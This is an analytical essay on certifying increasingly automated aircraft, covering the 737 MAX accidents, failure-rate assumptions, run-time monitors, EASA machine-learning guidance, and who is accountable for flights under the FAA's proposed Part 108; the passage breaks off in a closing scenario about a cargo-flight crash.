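Suppose a blocked sensor that also feeds the operator's display causes one in five dangerous failures. The operator sees a normal reading and misses all of these failures, but catches 90 percent of the rest. Overall, the operator catches 72 percent, so the accident rate is nearly three times the estimate based on a 90 percent catch rate.

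Replacing the person with a second computer does not remove this problem. If two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that stops both, such as a mistake in shared software, they will fail together about once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often.

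Martos and Duerksen found a similar dependence in a draft rule that the FAA had given them to review. The rule would require a drone's emergency recovery system to switch to the battery if the main electrical supply failed completely. In a battery-powered aircraft, however, the battery may be the main supply, in which case the emergency system would rely on the part that had failed. The rule would also prevent the designer from using a small wind-driven generator instead.

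### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on each, one sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which caused software called MCAS to push the nose down.

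Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack, where its larger engines tended to push the nose up. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major hazard. It expected crews to recognise the mistaken movement and begin correcting it within about four seconds, switching off the stabiliser's electric motor if necessary. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual it gave pilots.

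The NTSB examined these assumptions in September 2019 and found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the stabiliser problem among these warnings. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

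The independence assumption failed here, because the same faulty sensor caused the dangerous movement and set off the alarms that made it harder to diagnose. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after a pilot stopped correcting it. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but apparently could not turn the manual wheel at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

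The night before the first accident, another crew survived the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft, flying from Bali to Jakarta with an extra pilot in the cockpit. When the nose kept dropping, they switched off the motor and completed the flight. One success among three crews is too little evidence to estimate how often crews would catch the fault, but Boeing's classification depended on them succeeding almost every time.

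Boeing's redesign moved much of the burden to the system. MCAS now compares two sensors, normally activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with new training for pilots.

Assessors still have no established industry guide for checking this kind of assumption. Neogi and colleagues report that after the accidents, regulators asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, to address human responses in safety assessment. A subcommittee has begun drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety assessors should work together.

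The problem is harder with new kinds of aircraft because assessors have no long record of how operators respond. Neogi and colleagues expect assessors to need new evidence from dedicated studies. For the cargo aircraft, a useful simulation would include the telephone call and the other alarms as well as the falling oil pressure.

### Jobs that pass to the system

The system's first job is to monitor itself. In the more automated of Martos and Duerksen's two designs, when a navigation sensor fails, the aircraft switches to a backup, stays in the same flight mode and tells the pilot which sensor failed. If a circuit breaker trips and cuts power to a flight computer, a second computer takes over and the system tries once to reset the breaker. Such failures should never require the pilot to act quickly. Martos and Duerksen chose this approach partly because pilots have become absorbed in a minor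 fault and then lost control of the aircraft.

The detector can also fail, and may do so without anyone noticing. Suppose the cargo aircraft's oil-pressure detector fails once in 10,000 flight hours on average, and mechanics test it only once a year, after 2,000 hours. It would be broken for about 9 percent of the flying time, which is nearly all of the 10 percent of failures that the earlier calculation allowed the system to miss. Testing the detector before every 90-minute flight would reduce that time to less than 0.01 percent. A draft engine rule that Martos and Duerksen reviewed similarly requires a means to test electronic overspeed protection at least once each time the engine starts and stops.

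**Detecting traffic.** The law requires pilots to be vigilant so that they can see and avoid other aircraft, but it sets no minimum share of aircraft that a pilot must see. An engineer needs that number, and also needs to know at what distance and in what weather a sensor must work. The FAA lists among its challenges setting requirements for tasks that humans have traditionally done, like this one.

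DO-365, an existing standard, deals with traffic partly by restricting how remotely piloted aircraft fly. According to Martos and Duerksen, it requires them to fly under air traffic control and use published instrument approaches. If an aircraft detects a possible collision during an approach, it can only break off the landing. Martos and Duerksen consider this too restrictive and want these aircraft to join ordinary airport traffic and adjust their approach around others, as pilots do. That would be more useful to operators, but the automation would have to judge what other pilots were about to do.

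An automated system must detect when conditions are outside its limits. An aircraft approved for a 20-knot crosswind can measure the wind, but limits are harder to check for a camera-based landing system, because snow or low sun may change the image in ways that no other sensor detects. The system has to check whether the image resembles those it was tested on while the aircraft still has enough fuel to divert. If it detects the problem only at 50 feet, it may have no good options left.

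**Choosing a diversion.** In Martos and Duerksen's design, when a failure reduces what the aircraft can do, the aircraft works out its new range and whether it can still land vertically, then proposes one or more landing places. Once the pilot approves a plan, the aircraft sends it to air traffic control as a request, with the reason, such as "unable to conduct vertical flight". If the old plan becomes impossible before the pilot approves a new one, the aircraft adopts the new one, declares an emergency and tells controllers where it is going.

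This lets the operator improve the plan without making safety depend on the operator's response. Besides a list of airports, the aircraft needs a way to check that a runway is long enough and open, and that it can reach the runway in its damaged state.

### Checking complex software during the flight

Some software is too complicated to check in every situation it may encounter. A route planner trained on data may work very well and still occasionally produce an absurd route. Run-time assurance deals with this by putting a much simpler program, the monitor, between the planner and the controls.

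The monitor compares each command with limits that a person can state exactly, such as a minimum height or a forbidden area. It does nothing while the planner stays within these limits. If the aircraft is about to break one, the monitor gives control to a simple backup, which might level off and climb. The F-16's ground-collision system works similarly, except that it overrides a pilot.

The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the cargo aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and must not go below 1,000 feet. It loses 50 feet in the two seconds the backup takes to gain control, and another 100 feet while leveling off. The monitor must therefore act by 1,150 feet. If the altimeter may read 50 feet too high, the monitor must act when the reading is 1,200 feet. A larger margin would protect better against error but would interrupt more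 flights that were in no danger.

If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one mistake in 1,000, a dangerous mistake will go uncorrected once in a million hours. This again assumes that the failures are independent. If the planner flies into a hill because its map is wrong, a monitor using the same map will not detect the mistake.

Run-time assurance works best for limits that are easy to measure. The system can enforce "stay above 1,000 feet" with an altimeter, but to enforce "do not land in a field with people in it", it needs a way to recognise people, which may be another complicated program that somebody has to check.

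### How reliable the automation must be

A company cannot show by test flying alone that a failure is this rare. To be 95 percent confident that it happens less than once in 10 million hours, the company would need about 30 million hours without a failure. The fleet of 100 cargo aircraft would take 150 years to fly that long. Developers therefore depend heavily on design assurance, in which they write down what the system must do, then use reviews and tests to show that the hardware and software do it. This work must be more thorough for systems whose failure would be more serious.

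Martos and Duerksen propose limits for flight-control failures in aircraft that rely on computers to move the control surfaces. These limits are their own recommendations, not FAA policy.

| Aircraft | Highest rate of catastrophic failure |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1 passenger, mainly for recreation | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Up to 1 passenger, other uses | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 2 to 6 passengers | 1 in 10 million hours |
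| 7 to 9 passengers | 1 in 100 million hours |
| 10 to 19 passengers | 1 in 1 billion hours |
| Up to 6 passengers, commercial flights over cities | 1 in 100 million hours |

For aircraft in general, they aim for about ten times the safety of general aviation today. They assume that automation will eliminate today's accidents from loss of control and from flying a working aircraft into the ground, but that control-system failures will cause a tenth as many accidents. The limit is stricter over cities because of the people underneath, whose number does not depend on how many seats the aircraft has. The cargo aircraft would have to meet a limit of one in 10 million over open country, and one in 100 million if it flew commercially over a city.

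They also count the pilot as part of the control system. The pilot may fail by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing, and the designer must allow for whichever is worse. They put the pilot's failure rate at 0.7 per 100,000 flight hours, which is 70 times the limit for catastrophic failures in an aircraft with two to six passengers. The design would therefore have to stop at least 98.6 percent of pilot failures from becoming catastrophic, or about 99.9 percent over a city.

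The figure of 0.7 in 100,000 is the number of pilot failures per hour of flying. The earlier formula uses the share of equipment failures that a pilot misses, which is the chance that the pilot overlooks or mishandles a failure once it has happened. That chance could be 10 percent or 50 percent, so an assessor who put the hourly figure into the formula would make the pilot look like an almost perfect monitor.

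Another proposal is that no single event, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. The proposal's examples include a software bug, an incapacitated pilot, a pilot's action, ice that overwhelms every airspeed probe and jammed satellite navigation. MCAS would have failed this test, because one false sensor reading could start the whole sequence. The rule is good because it does not depend on anyone estimating a tiny probability correctly.

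Under one proposal, any failure that makes a commercial aircraft over a city land outside a suitable landing place would count as catastrophic. A single engine is very unlikely to meet a limit of one failure in 100 million hours. The cargo aircraft could still comply if it always stayed within gliding distance of a suitable landing place and could reliably glide there and stop.

The proposals make an exception for an aircraft that touches down with less than 94,000 foot-pounds of energy. Martos and Duerksen base this limit on experience with a 3,600-pound aeroplane descending under a parachute at about 17 knots. The standard formula gives that aeroplane only about 46,000 foot-pounds, so they may have left out the factor of one-half. The FAA should check the limit before using it, because it is about twice the energy in the example.

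Their test for removing the pilot as a backup is more persuasive. They would stop teaching pilots to do a task by hand once the automation is so reliable that keeping the manual method makes flying less safe. Pilots can crash while practising a manual approach, and may fly one badly in a real emergency. To apply this test fairly, a regulator would need accident rates for the same kind of approach with and without the manual backup.

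### What EASA asks of machine learning

Ordinary design assurance traces each requirement to the software that implements it. With machine learning, part of the software's behaviour comes from its training examples. EASA notes that this may make the behaviour difficult to describe fully in requirements, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process.

EASA asks for evidence about both the data and the model. Developers need to control how they collect, select and label the data, and show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. They must also test whether the model works on examples that were not used to train it, and whether it still works when conditions vary.

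A program can have high overall accuracy and still fail often in conditions that are rare in the data. Suppose developers test a program that recognises safe landing places on 10,000 images, of which 50 show snow. If it gets half of the snowy images wrong and everything else right, its accuracy is 99.75 percent, but in winter it could be wrong half the time. The developers could collect more snowy images. They could instead declare snow outside the operating limits, but then the aircraft must be able to recognise snow.

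Applicants must keep gathering evidence after the system is approved. EASA asks how they will detect falling performance, cyber threats and "data drift" (a gradual change in the inputs). For example, if an airport repaints its markings, a program trained on the old ones may start making mistakes even though nobody has changed its code.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. Their terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on EASA's 2024 guidance for Levels 1 and 2.

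These are the levels at which AI assists people or works under their oversight. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. It also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

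The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper (2026) offers draft guidance for machine-learning systems meant to run unwatched (Level 3), while the detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07 are for systems that a person still oversees. Issue 03 also adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic that people can usually inspect more easily.

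EASA links the amount of evidence required to how far people rely on the result. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, an aircraft's automation needs more evidence when the person who checks it is removed.

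### The saves that nobody counts

All of these methods deal best with anticipated problems. Pilots also deal with unanticipated ones, and an accident rate does not show how often they do. In a study of major incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite, the crew had to work out their own response to a malfunction in about a quarter of the rescues.

Those incidents were serious enough for someone to study, but many others leave little trace. The night before the first 737 MAX accident, a Lion Air crew kept the same aircraft flying, which hid how dangerous its fault was. They reported some of the faulty readings in the maintenance log, but not that the stall warning had shaken the control column throughout the flight or that they had switched off the stabiliser's motor. Indonesian investigators found that this information could have helped both the mechanics and the next crew.

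In 2019, Neogi's co-author Jon Holbrook and other NASA researchers tried to estimate how much pilots contribute. They used an earlier finding that airline crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. Comparing this with ten years of airline accidents, they calculated that crews manage about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident in which pilot error plays a part.

The estimate shows how little a safety assessor learns by studying only the flights that crash. It doesn't mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause, because many of the malfunctions would have been harmless if the crew had ignored them, and automation could handle many of the others.

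Pilots also cause accidents that automation could prevent. Martos and Duerksen cite an NTSB figure of about one loss-of-control accident in every 100,000 flight hours, and report that the rate of pilot-error accidents in single-pilot aircraft has stopped falling despite better training. A fair comparison of aircraft with and without pilots has to count both the accidents pilots cause and the ones they prevent.

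Suppose that in a million flight hours pilots cause seven accidents, which is Martos and Duerksen's failure rate if every pilot failure ends in a crash. Suppose also that the automation meets 20 dangerous problems it cannot handle, and that pilots resolve 12 of them. There would then be 15 accidents with pilots (the seven they cause and the eight problems they fail to resolve) and 20 without them.

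Now suppose that better automation handles half of the 20 problems, and pilots still resolve 60 percent of the rest. There would then be 11 accidents with pilots and 10 without. A small improvement in automation can change which option has fewer accidents, and nobody has good figures for the number of problems or the share that pilots resolve.

Designers can also choose a middle course, in which the operator doesn't watch but can still help with an unforeseen problem. This requires information and controls that routine flights don't need. Martos and Duerksen would let designers leave out displays and controls that the crew would use only for failures that the automation detects and handles. The FAA, in contrast, asks designers to also consider what a pilot would need in unforeseen conditions. Removing a display simplifies training, but it may also remove information that someone would need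 to save the aircraft.

The FAA's position is safer while the number of saves is unknown. A manufacturer could begin to count them by running new automation on piloted flights without connecting it to the controls and recording what it would have done. Each time the pilot dealt with a problem, engineers could check whether the automation would have detected it and chosen a safe response. They should also record cases where the automation was right and the pilot was wrong.

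When no pilot is watching, the aircraft itself has to supply the records of the flight. A draft FAA rule would have allowed a drone's log to contain only the data it sends to the ground. Martos and Duerksen recommend that the aircraft also store data on board when transmission fails, because otherwise the log would be blank for the part of the flight investigators may most need.

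## Who answers for the safety of the flight

If the cargo aircraft crashes after its engine fails, the stored data may show that the oil-pressure sensor had stopped working weeks earlier. The person who must then explain why nobody noticed may not be the one who must pay for the damage, and the operator on duty may be neither of them.

### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

"The pilot is responsible for the flight" can mean several things. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, defines authority, responsibility and accountability separately. The table below includes these three terms and adds legal liability, which the paper leaves out.

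| Term | Meaning | On the cargo flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The power to give orders or make decisions | The operator may order a diversion |
| Responsibility | The duty to carry out an assigned task | The operator has to respond to alerts |
| Accountability | The duty to answer for an action | The operator or the company explains to the FAA why the aircraft did not divert |
| Liability | The legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty | The company pays for the barn that the aircraft hit |

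One person can have some of these without the others. A court can order a company to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the managers did nothing wrong. The parties can also settle who pays without settling who was to blame, as when Boeing accepted in 2021 that it had to compensate the families of those killed on Ethiopian flight 302.

Blanks and colleagues accept that people delegate authority and responsibility to automation. For example, an autopilot has authority over the control surfaces, which the pilot can usually revoke. A system can carry the safety burden in the same sense, because a machine can do the work of preventing and handling failures.

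Holding someone to account means asking for their reasons, judging those reasons, and possibly imposing a penalty that gives them cause to act differently next time. Engineers can reconstruct why a program turned the aircraft left, but a fine or a suspended licence has no effect on the program, which changes only when people change it. Blanks and colleagues conclude that accountability "can only reside with a human or human-based organizational entity".

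When a system takes over the job of catching failures, a person or an organisation has to answer for how well it does this. This could be the manufacturer that designed the system, the operating company that chose and maintains it, or the operator who oversees it. Unless the rules change, the duty stays with whoever had it when pilots did the work.

### The pilot in command

In the United States, the pilot in command answers for the safety of the flight. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. The same section lets the pilot break the operating rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands. The FAA can then require the pilot to submit a written report.

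The international rules are much the same. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". This wording covers a captain whose co-pilot is flying, and it applies equally when the autopilot is flying. The pilot in command may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary, and has final authority over the aircraft. The European Union repeats these provisions in its own rules of the air.

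If the cargo operator is the pilot in command, they are directly responsible for the aircraft while planning tomorrow's loads. These rules assume that the person named can use their authority in practice. Blanks and colleagues ask how far a pilot in command can do the job without being able to control the aircraft directly, and what happens to command when one person has several flights.

The power to break rules in an emergency raises a harder problem, because US law gives it to the pilot in command and not to the company. If an engine is failing and the nearest runway lies beyond closed airspace, a pilot could decide to cross that airspace and explain later, but software could do so only if somebody had written that response in advance. Blanks and colleagues suggest that a regulator might approve such responses as part of the company's procedures. That would work for emergencies someone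 has foreseen, but pilots need this power most in emergencies that nobody has.

Blanks and colleagues also suggest separating control authority, the power to fly the aircraft, from command authority, which includes the power to depart from rules and procedures. Automation might take all of the control authority while a person kept command authority. They note that EASA makes the same distinction in a recent opinion, which states that "a human is always in command". The distinction is helpful, but a person who cannot tell what is happening can make little use of command authority.

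### How the FAA divides the duties

The FAA's 2025 framework for automation spreads the duties more widely than section 91.3 does.

| Party | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Design, develop and produce systems that perform their intended function; design for the way pilots can be expected to behave |
| Pilot | Conduct each flight safely, given the aircraft's systems and the actual conditions |
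| Operating company | Support the pilot before and during the flight; choose procedures that suit the automation and the environment |

The pilot, along with the company if there is one, is also responsible for keeping the aircraft in the condition the FAA approved. If another firm modifies a system, the manufacturer's responsibility can pass to that firm.

Manufacturers have a duty to design for expected behaviour. The FAA says the designer must decide the pilot's role and ensure that a qualified pilot can perform it. A manufacturer that relies on an operator to notice a silent failure while doing other work has not met that duty, whatever its manual says about monitoring.

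However, the framework leaves one large duty with the pilot, who must use "the capabilities available to them" to manage conditions that neither the designer nor the company foresaw. In an ordinary aeroplane, those capabilities include the controls, the radio and the view from the window, whereas the cargo operator has a tablet and a satellite link. If the operator has the same duty but fewer capabilities, they are responsible for more than they can manage.

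### Decisions that move from the crew to the designer

An airline makes many decisions about a flight before it departs. US regulations use the term "operational control" for authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. Senior managers approve the procedures, and pilots and dispatchers apply them. Dispatchers plan flights and follow their progress from the ground, and US airline rules make the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning each flight.

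Blanks and colleagues argue that automation moves some of these decisions to the manufacturer. Suppose a captain and a dispatcher see a line of storms and agree to pass 20 miles to the north. On a mission-level aircraft, an engineer who never sees the storm may have set the 20 miles two years earlier, for every aircraft of that type. If 20 miles is too close, the mistake affects the whole fleet, whereas a captain's mistake would affect one flight.

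The change also makes it harder to correct a mistake. An airline that has a frightening encounter at 20 miles can tell its pilots that evening to use 30. A company with automated aircraft may have to wait for the manufacturer to write, test and release new software. Blanks and colleagues ask how such changes would reach the aircraft quickly, since today's safety management systems assume that a company can change its own procedures.

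They think the operating company should remain accountable for what the automation decides, because the company buys it, configures it, maintains it and writes the procedures for using it. They compare this to maintenance, where an airline that sends an engine to an outside workshop still has to make sure the workshop follows the airline's approved procedures.

The comparison only partly holds. An airline can visit the workshop, inspect the engine and switch to another workshop if it is dissatisfied, but it usually cannot inspect a manufacturer's route planner in the same way. If the planner uses machine learning, reading the code would explain little. Blanks and colleagues partly accept this. They say the company needs a way to oversee and guide the automation, and some insight into how it decides and how different settings affect it. The manufacturer has to define what the automation can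 do and where its limits are.

Those conditions suggest a better rule than making the company answer for everything. The company should answer for the 20 miles if it chose that distance from a menu, but the manufacturer should answer if it fixed the distance and the company could not change it.

### Part 108

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposed rule, Part 108 of the US aviation regulations, that would move many of the pilot's duties to the operating company. It covers drones that fly beyond the sight of anyone controlling them, for purposes such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would fly at or below 400 feet, and some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The rule would not cover the cargo aircraft, which flies between airports at higher altitudes, but it shows how a regulator might rewrite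 the pilot's job.

Older rules treat equipment as a tool for the pilot. Airliners, for example, must carry weather radar so that a pilot can see the weather, as Commercial UAV News notes. According to the FAA's explanation, quoted in DroneXL (2025), Part 108 instead gives most of the pilot's functions to technology. The FAA calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company must meet the requirements for safe operation and make sure that its staff are qualified.

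| Role | Duties | Qualification and powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating company | Safe operation, approved flying area, procedures for a lost link, records | FAA permit for lower-risk work, certificate for higher-risk work |
| Operations supervisor | Overall safety and security; making sure that staff are trained and flights follow the rules | Training, experience or expertise, as judged by the company |
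| Flight coordinator | Overseeing flights directly and intervening if necessary | Five hours' experience on that model in the past 12 months; can give simple commands |
| Manufacturer | Testing the aircraft; publishing its limits and how many one coordinator may oversee | Declares that the design meets accepted industry standards |

FAA-approved outside data services could also help keep drones apart. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an FAA pilot's licence.

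The supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. Section 91.3 uses almost exactly these words for a pilot in command, but Part 108 would apply them to a manager who may have a hundred drones in the air and be watching none of them. The supervisor's main duties are training, staffing and procedures, and a manager can fairly answer for those. It would be much less fair to make the manager answer for one drone's turn towards a power line, unless the turn resulted from the manager's decisions about those duties.

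The flight coordinator is closer to the event but has limited means of affecting it. The FAA would ban sticks, throttles and pedals, including the hand controllers that hobbyists use. Coordinators could use buttons and touchscreens to give simple commands, such as a new height, speed or heading. This would give them some control over the flight path. A coordinator who noticed an approaching helicopter in time could send a drone below it, so DroneXL slightly overstates the limits when it says coordinators would have very little control.

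The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many companies that operate drones also objected, warning that the proposal would rule out traditional control by a pilot. Under the current rules for small drones, an unlicensed person may fly one under supervision only if the supervising pilot can immediately take direct control. Part 108 would remove that safeguard and rely on the aircraft to stay stable by itself.

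Some flights might have no coordinator. The fact sheet lists the position as required for companies that hold a certificate, but DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. Under that reading, if the FAA accepted a design that needed no coordinator, nobody would have to monitor the flight. When a flight does have a coordinator, the company may not assign that person more aircraft than they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). This limit is sensible, and it puts the duty on the company, which writes the work schedule.

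Critics also worry about training. In its comment to the FAA, Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, pointed out that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. Coordinators would have no comparable standard test. DroneXL (2025) reports that the school wanted them to hold a drone pilot's licence with an extra rating for automated flights. The school would benefit from such a requirement, but licensing also matters for accountability. After Northwest 188, the FAA revoked the pilots' licences. A coordinator would have no licence to revoke, so a penalty of that kind would have to fall on the company's permit or certificate.

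The proposal does require the company to produce useful evidence. The company would have to record each flight's path and assigned staff, and report malfunctions that sent a drone into unauthorised areas. Pilot Institute's guide to the rule adds that the company would have to report an emergency departure from the rules within ten days, much as a pilot in command may have to now.

Part 108 is not yet final. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the final rule's contents were not yet public. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, told an industry meeting that the published proposal "is very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes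 back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

The FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January, but only on devices that make aircraft electronically detectable and on right-of-way rules. More than half of the earlier comments had concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The reopening gives no particular reason to expect new duties for supervisors and coordinators, though the FAA may have changed those duties in response to the original comments.

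### When blaming the operator is unfair

A rule can name someone as responsible without making it fair to blame them. The case for excusing a mission-level operator runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a failure only if they knew about it, or should have known, and could have done something about it.
2. A mission-level operator often doesn't know how the aircraft is flying at a given moment and has little power over its path.
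3. It is therefore often unfair to blame that operator when something goes wrong with the path.

Responsibility depends largely on what a person should have known. The Northwest pilots did not know they had passed Minneapolis, but it was their job to know, so their ignorance was no excuse. The cargo operator's company has told the operator to plan loads during the cruise. If it has also said that the system monitors the engine, the operator has no duty to monitor it.

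The second premise is true of only some failures. An operator with a diversion button and four minutes' warning knows enough and can do enough to deal with low oil pressure. But an aircraft closing at 400 knots leaves too little time to respond, and spoofed navigation gives no warning. The argument therefore justifies excusing the operator only for particular failures, not for the whole flight.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when people ignore these differences. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In one of her cases, Air France 447, the pilots made an elementary mistake after the automation had handed them control with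 no clear explanation, but the public story focused on the mistake.

A car accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear duty to watch, so blaming her was fair. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and did little to keep her attentive.

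One way to detect a moral crumple zone is the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised. Investigators imagine other people with the same training, information and workload in the same seat. If many of them would probably have done the same, punishing the person involved will not make the next flight safer. Martos and Duerksen's battery-cooling test was close to a real-life version of this, since all three pilots made the same mistake.

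In some cases, perhaps nobody is to blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot predict what they will do after learning, and their users cannot control them closely enough, so neither group meets the usual conditions for responsibility. The cargo aircraft's oil-pressure alarm is not such a machine, because its designer can state exactly when it should sound. A route planner trained on data is closer to the machines Matthias described, especially if it goes on learning after delivery.

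Even a manufacturer that cannot predict a planner's next mistake can expect mistakes and estimate how often they will happen. It can limit where the planner operates, add a monitor to check it, or decide not to sell it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to allocate responsibility for a technology. The law has long made some owners pay for harm done by their animals, even when the owner was careful. Strict liability for defective products works in a similar way. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product.

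These rules compensate the victims, but they do not always identify a wrongdoer. After some accidents there may be none, if everyone took reasonable care and society had accepted the risk. People may find this unsatisfying, but wanting someone to blame is a poor reason to blame the operator.

### Accepting the role, setting the goal, refusing the flight

Defenders of the present law can answer the fairness argument by pointing out that the operator took the job voluntarily, with the title and the pay. They can also cite ship captains, who have long answered for mistakes by crew members they were not watching. That rule gives captains good reason to train the crew, inspect the ship and set firm standing orders. But captains can do those things, while an operator who cannot inspect or alter the software or test the detector lacks the means to perform the duty, even after agreeing to it.

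The operator also set the goal, which is a strong reason to hold them responsible when the harm follows from the goal itself. Someone who orders a delivery by noon through a mountain pass in winter should answer for choosing the pass and the deadline, but not for a planner that misread the terrain map. Similarly, a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address isn't responsible if the driver runs a red light.

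Finally, a pilot in command can refuse to take off, and a mission-level operator may keep this power even after losing most of the others. If the maintenance log shows an oil leak and the operator sends the aircraft anyway, they had both knowledge and control. This argument fails if the fault was hidden, because the operator had no way of knowing there was a reason to refuse. It is also weaker when the operator is under pressure to fly. An operator who has already cancelled two flights this month, and been criticized for it by a manager, is less free to refuse another than the rule implies.

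Operators can be treated fairly and still be required to explain what happened. Others need the operator's account, because the operator may be the only person who knows what was on the screen. An operator who expects punishment for every failure has a reason to stay silent. European law on reporting aviation incidents supports a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes in keeping with their training, but do not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations.

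### What pilots and manufacturers want

When someone is accountable for more than they can control, regulators can either give them back control or make whoever now has that control accountable. Pilots' organisations generally prefer to keep control with the pilot.

The European Cockpit Association demands that people keep full oversight and make all the decisions. Fairness supports this position. If the law continues to hold pilots responsible, they need the information and the final authority to decide. Letting software decide while the pilot answers for the result would create a moral crumple zone by design. A pilot with real authority can also resist a company that wants to fly in bad weather, and a pilot on board shares the danger.

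FLYING reports that US groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association fear that Part 108 would raise the risk to traditional aviation. These organisations represent people whose jobs automation may remove, which is a reason to examine their evidence but doesn't make their argument wrong.

The main weakness of a rule requiring pilots to oversee automation constantly is its assumption that they can. The missed call-outs in Casner and Schooler's experiment make this doubtful. When the automation is very reliable, the rule would hold pilots responsible for failures they were likely to miss, which is the unfairness it was meant to prevent.

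Manufacturers have no single position. The ASTM paper is a fair guide to one view, since its contributors include people from Wisk and the drone-delivery company Wing, alongside a NASA researcher and several consultants. They accept that a human or an organisation must always be accountable, and think it should normally be the operating company. This is sensible because the company decides where and when to fly, how many aircraft each person oversees and how often mechanics test the detectors, while a manufacturer thousands of miles away may not know any of this. A company can also pay for damage that would bankrupt an individual, and it can change its procedures for every later flight.

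Developers would add that keeping a person in the loop also leads to accidents. If automation prevents more crashes than it causes, rules that delay it to keep it clear who is to blame could result in more deaths. Blanks and colleagues warn that uncertainty over who is responsible may delay safer aircraft.

This position also suits the people who hold it, since a manufacturer has less to fear from a bad software decision when its customers answer for it. For the arrangement to be fair, the manufacturer has to disclose the software's limits and known faults, let the customer adjust what it will have to answer for, and remain responsible for defects the customer could not have found. The drone companies' complaint about manual control shows that some in the industry also want people to keep more power to act.

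The two camps agree more than their campaigns suggest, because both want whoever has authority to be accountable too. For tasks that a person can realistically watch and correct, the pilot should have both, as the pilots argue. When failures are too fast or too well hidden for the pilot to correct, keeping the pilot accountable helps nobody, and the duty should go to the company or the manufacturer.

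### Three endings for the cargo flight

Suppose the oil pressure falls, the engine stops, and the aircraft comes down on a farm building. If the operator is the pilot in command, responsibility under present law starts with them, whatever the cause. The findings of a fair inquiry would depend on the cause.

The operator ignored an alert that sounded four minutes before the engine stopped. They needed one minute to order a diversion but finished the load plan first. They knew about the alert, could have acted, and were responsible for responding to alerts, so they deserve much of the blame.

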